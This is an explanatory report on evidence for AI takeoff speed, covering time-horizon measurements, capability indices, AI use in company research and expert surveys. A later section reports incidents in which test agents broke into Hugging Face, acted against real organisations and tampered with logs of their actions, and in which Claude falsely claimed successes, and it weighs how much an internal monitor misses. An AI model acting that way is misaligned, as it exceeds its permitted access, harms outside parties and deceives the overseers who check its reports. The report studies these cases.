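### Whether dangerous abilities arrive first

AI can already outperform experts at written virology questions and typed persuasion, although it is far from general superintelligence. This supports the claim that some dangerous abilities will arrive before general ones. But the models that achieved these results are general-purpose, not narrow superhuman systems like a chess engine. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, for example, were among those that were more persuasive than the debate champions, and among those that did not increase the number of novices who completed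 the laboratory tasks.

The strengths are also narrower than the names of the fields suggest. An AI that answers virology questions better than virologists is not necessarily better at virology, and winning a short typed argument is only one kind of persuasion. A prediction that AI will become superhuman at "biology" before "business" could be right about the written parts of both and wrong about the rest.

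Researchers study virology, persuasion and cyber attack because they are worried about AI's abilities in these fields. To show that dangerous abilities arrive especially early, they would also need similar experiments in harmless fields, such as tax law or gardening. AI might be just as far ahead of the experts there, in which case the dangerous abilities would be part of a general rise in whatever AI can do through text and software.

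Even then, AI's knowledge of biology would be improving faster than its ability to help beginners in a laboratory. Trained biologists would be best placed to use that knowledge, since they can spot a wrong answer and already have the necessary skills, but the largest laboratory trial did not include them.

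## The record of progress: how fast, how sudden and how even

An experiment shows what AI systems could do at the time of the test. To measure how quickly they are improving, researchers need results from many years on a single scale. Ordinary tests rarely provide this, because once AI systems get nearly full marks, researchers write a harder test whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Progress on one test also doesn't reliably predict progress on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 could have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve sharply after 2016.

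### METR's time horizon

METR avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of all tasks on one scale, the time they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. If the odds of success fall by two-thirds whenever a task gets four times as long, a model that completes 75 per cent of 15-minute tasks will complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent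 horizon is one hour, and its 80 per cent horizon is about 10 minutes. The hour is the time a human takes, used as a measure of difficulty, and the model may finish in a few minutes.

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170.

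| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The growth rates in the last column are calculated from the doubling times. The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For the later periods, much of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the line between them is steeper.

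Later estimates, including ones from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and that the boost from this shift will fade once reinforcement learning is a large share of their spending.

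Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

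The best models passed through most of this easy stretch in 2024, so the 89-day figure probably exaggerates how fast they were improving. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon was about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Both horizons are above the easy stretch, and they imply a doubling roughly every 113 days. That estimate depends on only two models, however, and METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

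### The ceiling at 16 hours

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails, and it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, and the curve has the same slope as before. A model that completes six of them has an estimated horizon of about 27 hours, while one that completes eight has an estimate of about 92 hours. Two extra successes, which could be luck, more than triple the estimate, and the test has no tasks long enough to check which figure is right.

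Real estimates have become almost as imprecise. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

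METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

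The measure also has weaknesses that longer tasks won't fix. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. In the tasks he criticises, a computer scores the answer, nobody else is involved, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR acknowledges most of this. It compares the people it times to new hires who don't know the project, and says that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. These objections make it hard to say what a 12-hour horizon means for an actual job. They matter less for how fast the horizon is growing, unless AI is improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

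### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that have taken different tests. Its formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s says how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 per cent.

For example, if s is 1 and model X scores 73 per cent on an easy test and 50 per cent on a harder one, the harder test is one unit more difficult. If model Y scores 73 per cent on the harder test, it is one unit more capable than X, and the formula predicts that it would score about 88 per cent on the easy test, which it never took. When enough models share tests in this way, Epoch AI can place old and new models on one scale, even if they have no test in common. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5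 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than the previous rate of about 8. A later update, with data to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. So progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. If AI research were already accelerating itself across the industry, the yearly gain should be growing, but the public figures so far contain at most a hint of that.

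The index agrees well with the later time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Steady growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, just as steady gains in a chess rating correspond to exponential growth in the odds of winning.

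### A faster pace inside one company

The best evidence of a more recent acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR researchers examined internal data for 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

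Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the assessment "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

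The data also include three models that Anthropic had not released, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

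Naam offers another explanation, that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Suppose the industry's best models gain 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind draws level in a year. That company has gained 25 points, about 1.7 times the industry's pace, though the best models are improving no faster than before. This could explain why Anthropic sped up so much while Epoch's index, which follows the best public model from any company, hardly changed pace. The explanation is less plausible the further Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of everyone else's. METR says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

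### Jumps in the history of technology

These growth rates don't show whether progress comes in jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts looked for jumps in older technologies and measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If the record length for a bridge had been growing by 2 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 300 metres, that would be a jump of 150 years.

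In 37 technological trends, AI Impacts found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first nuclear weapons, and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far bigger than any before it. Large jumps do happen, but they are probably rarer than this count suggests, because AI Impacts mostly examined cases that somebody already suspected of being sudden.

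Some of the jumps depend heavily on what AI Impacts measured. Aeroplanes had been gaining range for years before 1919, but this didn't affect the record time for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The record then fell from days to hours. Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar because the first bombs were so expensive.

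AI capabilities could jump for a similar reason. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a "missing gears" case, in which the last component makes all the others useful. Its example is simulating a whole human brain. A simulation that is 99 per cent complete might have far less than 99 per cent of a person's abilities. If human-level AI instead needs many separate breakthroughs of similar size, no single one is likely to produce a large jump.

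The jumps in METR's record are small compared with those for bridges and bombs. Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But their 80 per cent horizons in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* are almost the same, at 70 minutes and 66 minutes. The apparent jump came mostly from the longest tasks, where the measurements are least reliable. Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a sudden jump. Its 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours was more than three times that of Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, an increase of that size would take about seven months. METR tested Mythos Preview within about two months of Opus 4.6's release, which would put it only about five months ahead of the trend.

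### From beginner to champion

Yudkowsky has argued that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and superintelligences. If so, AI could spend a long time below human level and then pass through the whole human range almost at once. AI Impacts tested this by checking how long machines took to get from beginner to champion level at particular tasks.

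Chess programs took almost half a century to go from playing like human beginners, in the late 1950s, to being reliably better than the best players, in the mid-2000s. Go took more than thirty years, and the video game StarCraft about twenty. Programs that recognise objects in photographs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

The range of human skill can be wide, at least in games, so AI can take a long time to cross it. But the last part of the crossing can be fast. Go programs spent decades at amateur level, then AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Those five months mattered more than the preceding decades to people who wanted to know when machines would overtake the experts.

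These records are weak evidence about general AI. A better chess program did not help anyone write the next one, so the records can't show how fast AI would cross a range of ability under recursive self-improvement. Computer chess also attracted few researchers and little money by today's standards.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The sharpest rise in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March, Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

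AI Impacts' method can't measure how many years of progress this rise represents, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. A rise from near zero to more than half also looks more abrupt in percentages than on other scales. In the units of Epoch's formula, with s set at 1, the score rose by about 4.4 between March and July and by about 1.4 in the next six weeks. Both rises average about one unit a month, which is extremely fast but not a sudden break. The similarity between the two rates could easily be a coincidence, because the data cover only three models from two companies.

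This may be partly because a game, like the attack in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber exercise, requires doing several things well in a row, so a gradual gain in skill can look sudden. The flight across the Atlantic was similar, since flying most of the way did not count as a crossing.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the model's memory. The 62.7 per cent score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The extra 37 points came entirely from the surrounding software, so they are a real improvement for a company that wants to use the model, but they don't show that the model itself became more capable.

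The strongest reason to doubt a general jump is that other measures did not jump. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose more than a hundredfold, while Epoch's index, which combines many tests, stayed close to its earlier trend. A large jump in one ability might barely move the index, since each test is only a small part of it, but a jump in general ability would raise scores on most tests at once and lift the index above its trend. Astra may have gained an important ability, such as learning an unfamiliar game by experiment, without improving as much at everything else.

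### Whether abilities rise together

Epoch's index is based on the assumption that one number can summarise a model. Statisticians test that assumption with factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If a single quantity explains nearly all the differences between models' scores, the tests have a strong common factor.

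These six imaginary models have taken a test of mathematics and a test of writing.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 90 |
| E | 85 | 85 |
| F (newest) | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between the mathematics and writing scores is 0.98, and a single factor accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation. A model's mathematics score therefore predicts its writing score quite well. Among the three newest models, however, the correlation is exactly −1, and each gain in mathematics comes with an equal loss in writing. The common factor is strong only because the sample includes old models that are bad at both.

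Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed a public leaderboard of 1,232 language models and a smaller one of 88, and found a single factor that explained 85 per cent of the variation in scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a large leaderboard contains many weak models, which strengthens the common factor as models A to C do in the table, and because three factors can themselves be correlated.

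A single score for general capability misses some differences between AI models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found that general capability was the largest component of benchmark scores, but that Anthropic's Claude models stood out on a second component. They tended to be good at acting as agents and weaker at tasks with images. A company's training choices can therefore push a model away from the common pattern.

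A strong common factor would be useful evidence for a general takeoff. It would mean that the developer with the best model for AI research probably also had one of the best for medicine and cyber attack. But it would not show that one underlying ability causes the others. Children's height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, and models' scores may rise together because newer models have had more computing power and more data of every kind. The correlation could disappear if a developer, or an automated research process, started to train hard on only a few abilities. Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow and broad capability describes this possibility.

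Correlations also ignore how AI compares with people. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower at negotiation than at mathematics, the correlation between the two would be perfect, yet AI might surpass mathematicians many years before it surpassed negotiators. And factor analysis covers only abilities that somebody has tested, which are usually ones that a computer can score.

### Where the leading models are still weak

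METR's November update included some work that a computer can't score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, in the company's own research, agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to run finished models.

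Performance is uneven even among similar tasks of roughly the same length. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Newer models don't improve at everything. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's more recent model, is more intelligent but less useful in many ways, though this is only one user's impression.

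METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several fields outside software, but at very different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours in software and about a minute in another field. The second is roughly a thousand times shorter, or ten doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the second field will reach 16 hours in 40 months. If they double every seven months, it will take almost six years. Someone who counts both fields would therefore see a takeoff several years longer than someone who counts only software, even with the same steady progress.

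That calculation assumes that the weaker field improves as fast as the stronger one. Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that the index-based estimate of the horizon is more than 30 times as long. From June to October, he says, the figure for OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If the gap keeps widening, the delay in messy work will be longer than the parallel trends suggest, and the error in forecasts based on software tests will grow each year.

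## What AI systems in use have done

In September 2026, two AI companies published figures on how much of their own research is done by AI. The figures come from real work, so they include the messy parts of a job that tests leave out. But the companies chose what to measure and measured it themselves.

### The quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude leads

Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached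 AL3 or AL4, but none had reached AL5, where a system would notice a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution alone.

We can infer little about speed from a 26 per cent share alone. If people used to do all of that work, and supervising Claude takes a tenth of the time that doing it themselves did, they save about 23 per cent of their hours and can do roughly 30 per cent more work. They would also save time on the work at AL3. But Claude may also be leading work that nobody would have done before, which saves no time.

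The rise may also look more sudden than it was. If Claude was already doing most of a task in February but needed frequent correction, a modest gain in reliability could move that task from AL3 to AL4. Many tasks that were already close to AL4 could reach it within a few months.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. These records probably miss ideas that nobody wrote down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which should make figures like this easier to check.

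### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, it had used less agent time than human time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent work add the same amount to the total whether the agent succeeds or fails.

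Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI says they generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and those tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition of an intern. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 67 per cent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 80 per cent.

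OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. Fewer of them were asking colleagues for technical help, which is a more modest sign of progress. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to lag behind them.

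### Whether research has doubled its pace

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it could attribute to AI. Its staff had estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic reasoned that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research doubts that Mythos made the staff four times as productive. It also guesses that progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's reasoning implies they would have to work about 40 times as fast.

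Suppose overall progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which researchers work. A fourfold speed-up in their work would then make progress 1.3 times as fast if doubling progress takes a 40-fold speed-up, or 1.8 times as fast if it takes only a fivefold one. The second figure is nearly the doubling Anthropic was looking for. The actual effect depends on how much faster researchers can make progress with the same computers, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle from company data either.

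Staff surveys are a poor way to measure productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate to calculate the feedback, which was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. If the estimate is too high, the actual feedback is even weaker.

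METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up a lot before it was fully automated. That objection looks stronger now than it did in May. Anthropic's capability index had started rising faster with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed to advances by human researchers, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. By the autumn, METR was attributing most of a roughly twofold speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, and in November Anthropic said it had met its own threshold, based on the models it expected to build. The April finding therefore describes the spring of 2026 and may already be out of date.

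### More code, few more releases

The clearest gains from AI have been in writing code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code each. The company's research does not appear to have become eight times as fast, since a speedup that large would be obvious even without a capability index.

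Suppose people take ten days to build a new feature. They spend four days writing code, two reviewing it, and four deciding what to build and waiting for tests.

| | Writing | Reviewing | Everything else | Total | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 days | 2 days | 4 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Writing is eight times as fast | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 days | 1.5 times |
| The same, but review takes twice as long | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 days | 1.2 times |

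The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain, as they do in automated research. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The last row is worse because reviewers may find it harder to check code that no colleague wrote. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

Extra code can also pile up waiting for review. If a team writes 15 changes a week and has time to review 20, it releases all 15. If AI lets it write 42, it releases only 20, so 180 per cent more code leads to 33 per cent more finished work.

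Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found in field data that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, so the extra releases may not have been worth much to users. The study does not show that code review held back releases. Programmers may also have used AI for less important code, or split the same work into more pieces.

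None of this sets a permanent limit. A company can also have AI review the code, though this weakens oversight somewhat, and the next slowest step will then limit its progress. If AI became good at each step in turn, overall progress might speed up slowly for years and then quickly once AI could do the last slow step well. Output per programmer would be a poor indicator of when that was about to happen.

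### Two papers that the experts rejected

Deciding which research is worth doing may remain a slow step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and separate credits for the chips its experiments needed. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

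The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no working signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

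The agents also handled criticism badly. Each could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and spotted many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. If AI can judge research this well, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training, and open-ended research would become more like the checkable tasks at which AI improves fastest. But both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises good work or just rejects everything.

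Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of them were co-authors of the study. So were Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* for a less dramatic view of AI. The research team released the reviews for others to check, and much of the other material. The team also repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

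Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving scores on well-defined measures, the agents' weaknesses may hardly matter. AI systems have already produced better solutions than people to a research problem in AI safety, as Chan and colleagues note, and a computer could score those solutions.

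### A spying campaign and tests that escaped

Most incidents so far have involved cyber attacks. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, agents in tests at the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing firm Irregular, describes a smaller case in which a few test agents tried to get into a real company's systems.

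The AI systems were strong at hacking and could keep at it with little guidance. At Hugging Face they also worked together well, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They were weaker at judgement and concealment. In the spying campaign, Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had, so the people running it had to check its work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with the records of their actions, but investigators still reconstructed much of what happened.

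People contributed a great deal in every case. The spies chose the targets and made the main decisions. In the tests, people had told the agents to hack something, provided the computers, and failed to seal them off properly. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real internet address, and had left the test connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute says its own design choices were partly responsible for its incident. Willison (2026) adds that the institute had switched off the models' safety filters.

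The harm was small compared with the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic said that only a few of the spies' attempts succeeded. The agents at Hugging Face obtained private information. The UK institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 test attempts, none of which succeeded, and knew of no real-world harm. But spies usually want to avoid visible damage, and the test agents were trying to get results on a test. The size of the harm is therefore weak evidence of how much damage the same systems could do for someone who wanted to cause it.

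The way the attacks ended is less reassuring. Anthropic could close the spies' accounts because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or can monitor, but closing accounts would not stop someone from using a model that anyone can download. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then shut down part of its training system and brought it back with tighter restrictions.

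OpenAI placed further limits on its Astra model in August. In the work OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent the next week, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. Restricting one dangerous model may therefore slow research much less than it reduces use of that model.

These cases support the claim that one strong ability can do damage when people supply the rest, as in the six-stage plan. They also show that agents can get beyond their limits without being superintelligent, although none got far towards a takeover. The models were general-purpose, so the cases are not examples of a narrow superhuman system. A program that could only find software flaws would probably not have organised itself with hundreds of others.

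### The incidents nobody sees

Known incidents are an unrepresentative sample. Test agents are observed, so their misbehaviour is more likely to be discovered than a criminal's use of a downloaded model. Noisy failed attacks are also easier to discover than quiet successful ones. Companies decide what to disclose, and Chan and colleagues describe companies' voluntary reporting on AI research as incomplete and uneven. A company might play down an incident to protect its reputation, or dramatize one to make its product sound powerful.

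Monitoring catches some problems, but it is hard to know what it misses. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. If every block was justified and the monitor caught 99 per cent of dangerous actions, more than 200 got through. Many of the blocks were probably false alarms, which would lower that number, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people look at about 50 of them.

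The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. If AI systems had a 5 per cent chance of causing one each year, there would still be about an 86 per cent chance of three years passing without one. Systems change from year to year, so several safe years with models that needed frequent human help are little evidence about the safety of models that don't.

OpenAI has promised to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and has already disclosed six cases, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. To work out how often such behaviour occurs, outsiders would also need to know how many agents were running, for how long, with what access, and how hard anyone had looked for it.

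## Surveys and forecasts of takeoff

No takeoff has happened yet, so records of AI systems in use can't show how long one would last. Researchers have therefore surveyed experts, and a few groups have built detailed forecasts.

### Two years or thirty

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people and got 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they avoided terms such as "AGI" and "singularity", which people associate with particular groups and opinions. They used "high-level machine intelligence" instead, which they defined as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that such a system will exist, and to say how likely it is that within two years of its arrival, or within thirty, some machine will be far better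 than any person at most professions.

The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts think a fast takeoff unlikely. But they counted anything up to two years as "fast", whereas in Bostrom's book the word means minutes to days. The answers also don't distinguish people who expect a takeoff of three years from people who expect 25, although governments could do far more in the longer one. The question was about "most professions", a less demanding standard than "virtually all domains".

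The answers varied a lot between the four groups they invited.

| Group | Replies | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

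Respondents from the AGI conferences gave 42 per cent of the replies, which raised the overall result. A simple average of the four group medians for thirty years is about 64 per cent. The AGI conference respondents also gave a higher average chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, at 24 per cent compared with 8 per cent among the most cited authors.

Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to see whether their views differed, but only three then responded. Those three did not generally expect human-level AI later than the other respondents did, though the sample is too small to show much.

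### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts has run a larger survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

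The surveys also use the term "high-level machine intelligence", but they set a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom did. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

AI Impacts asked some participants when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could take over every occupation, which it called "full automation of labour". Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the years by which participants saw a 50 per cent chance were decades apart.

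| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
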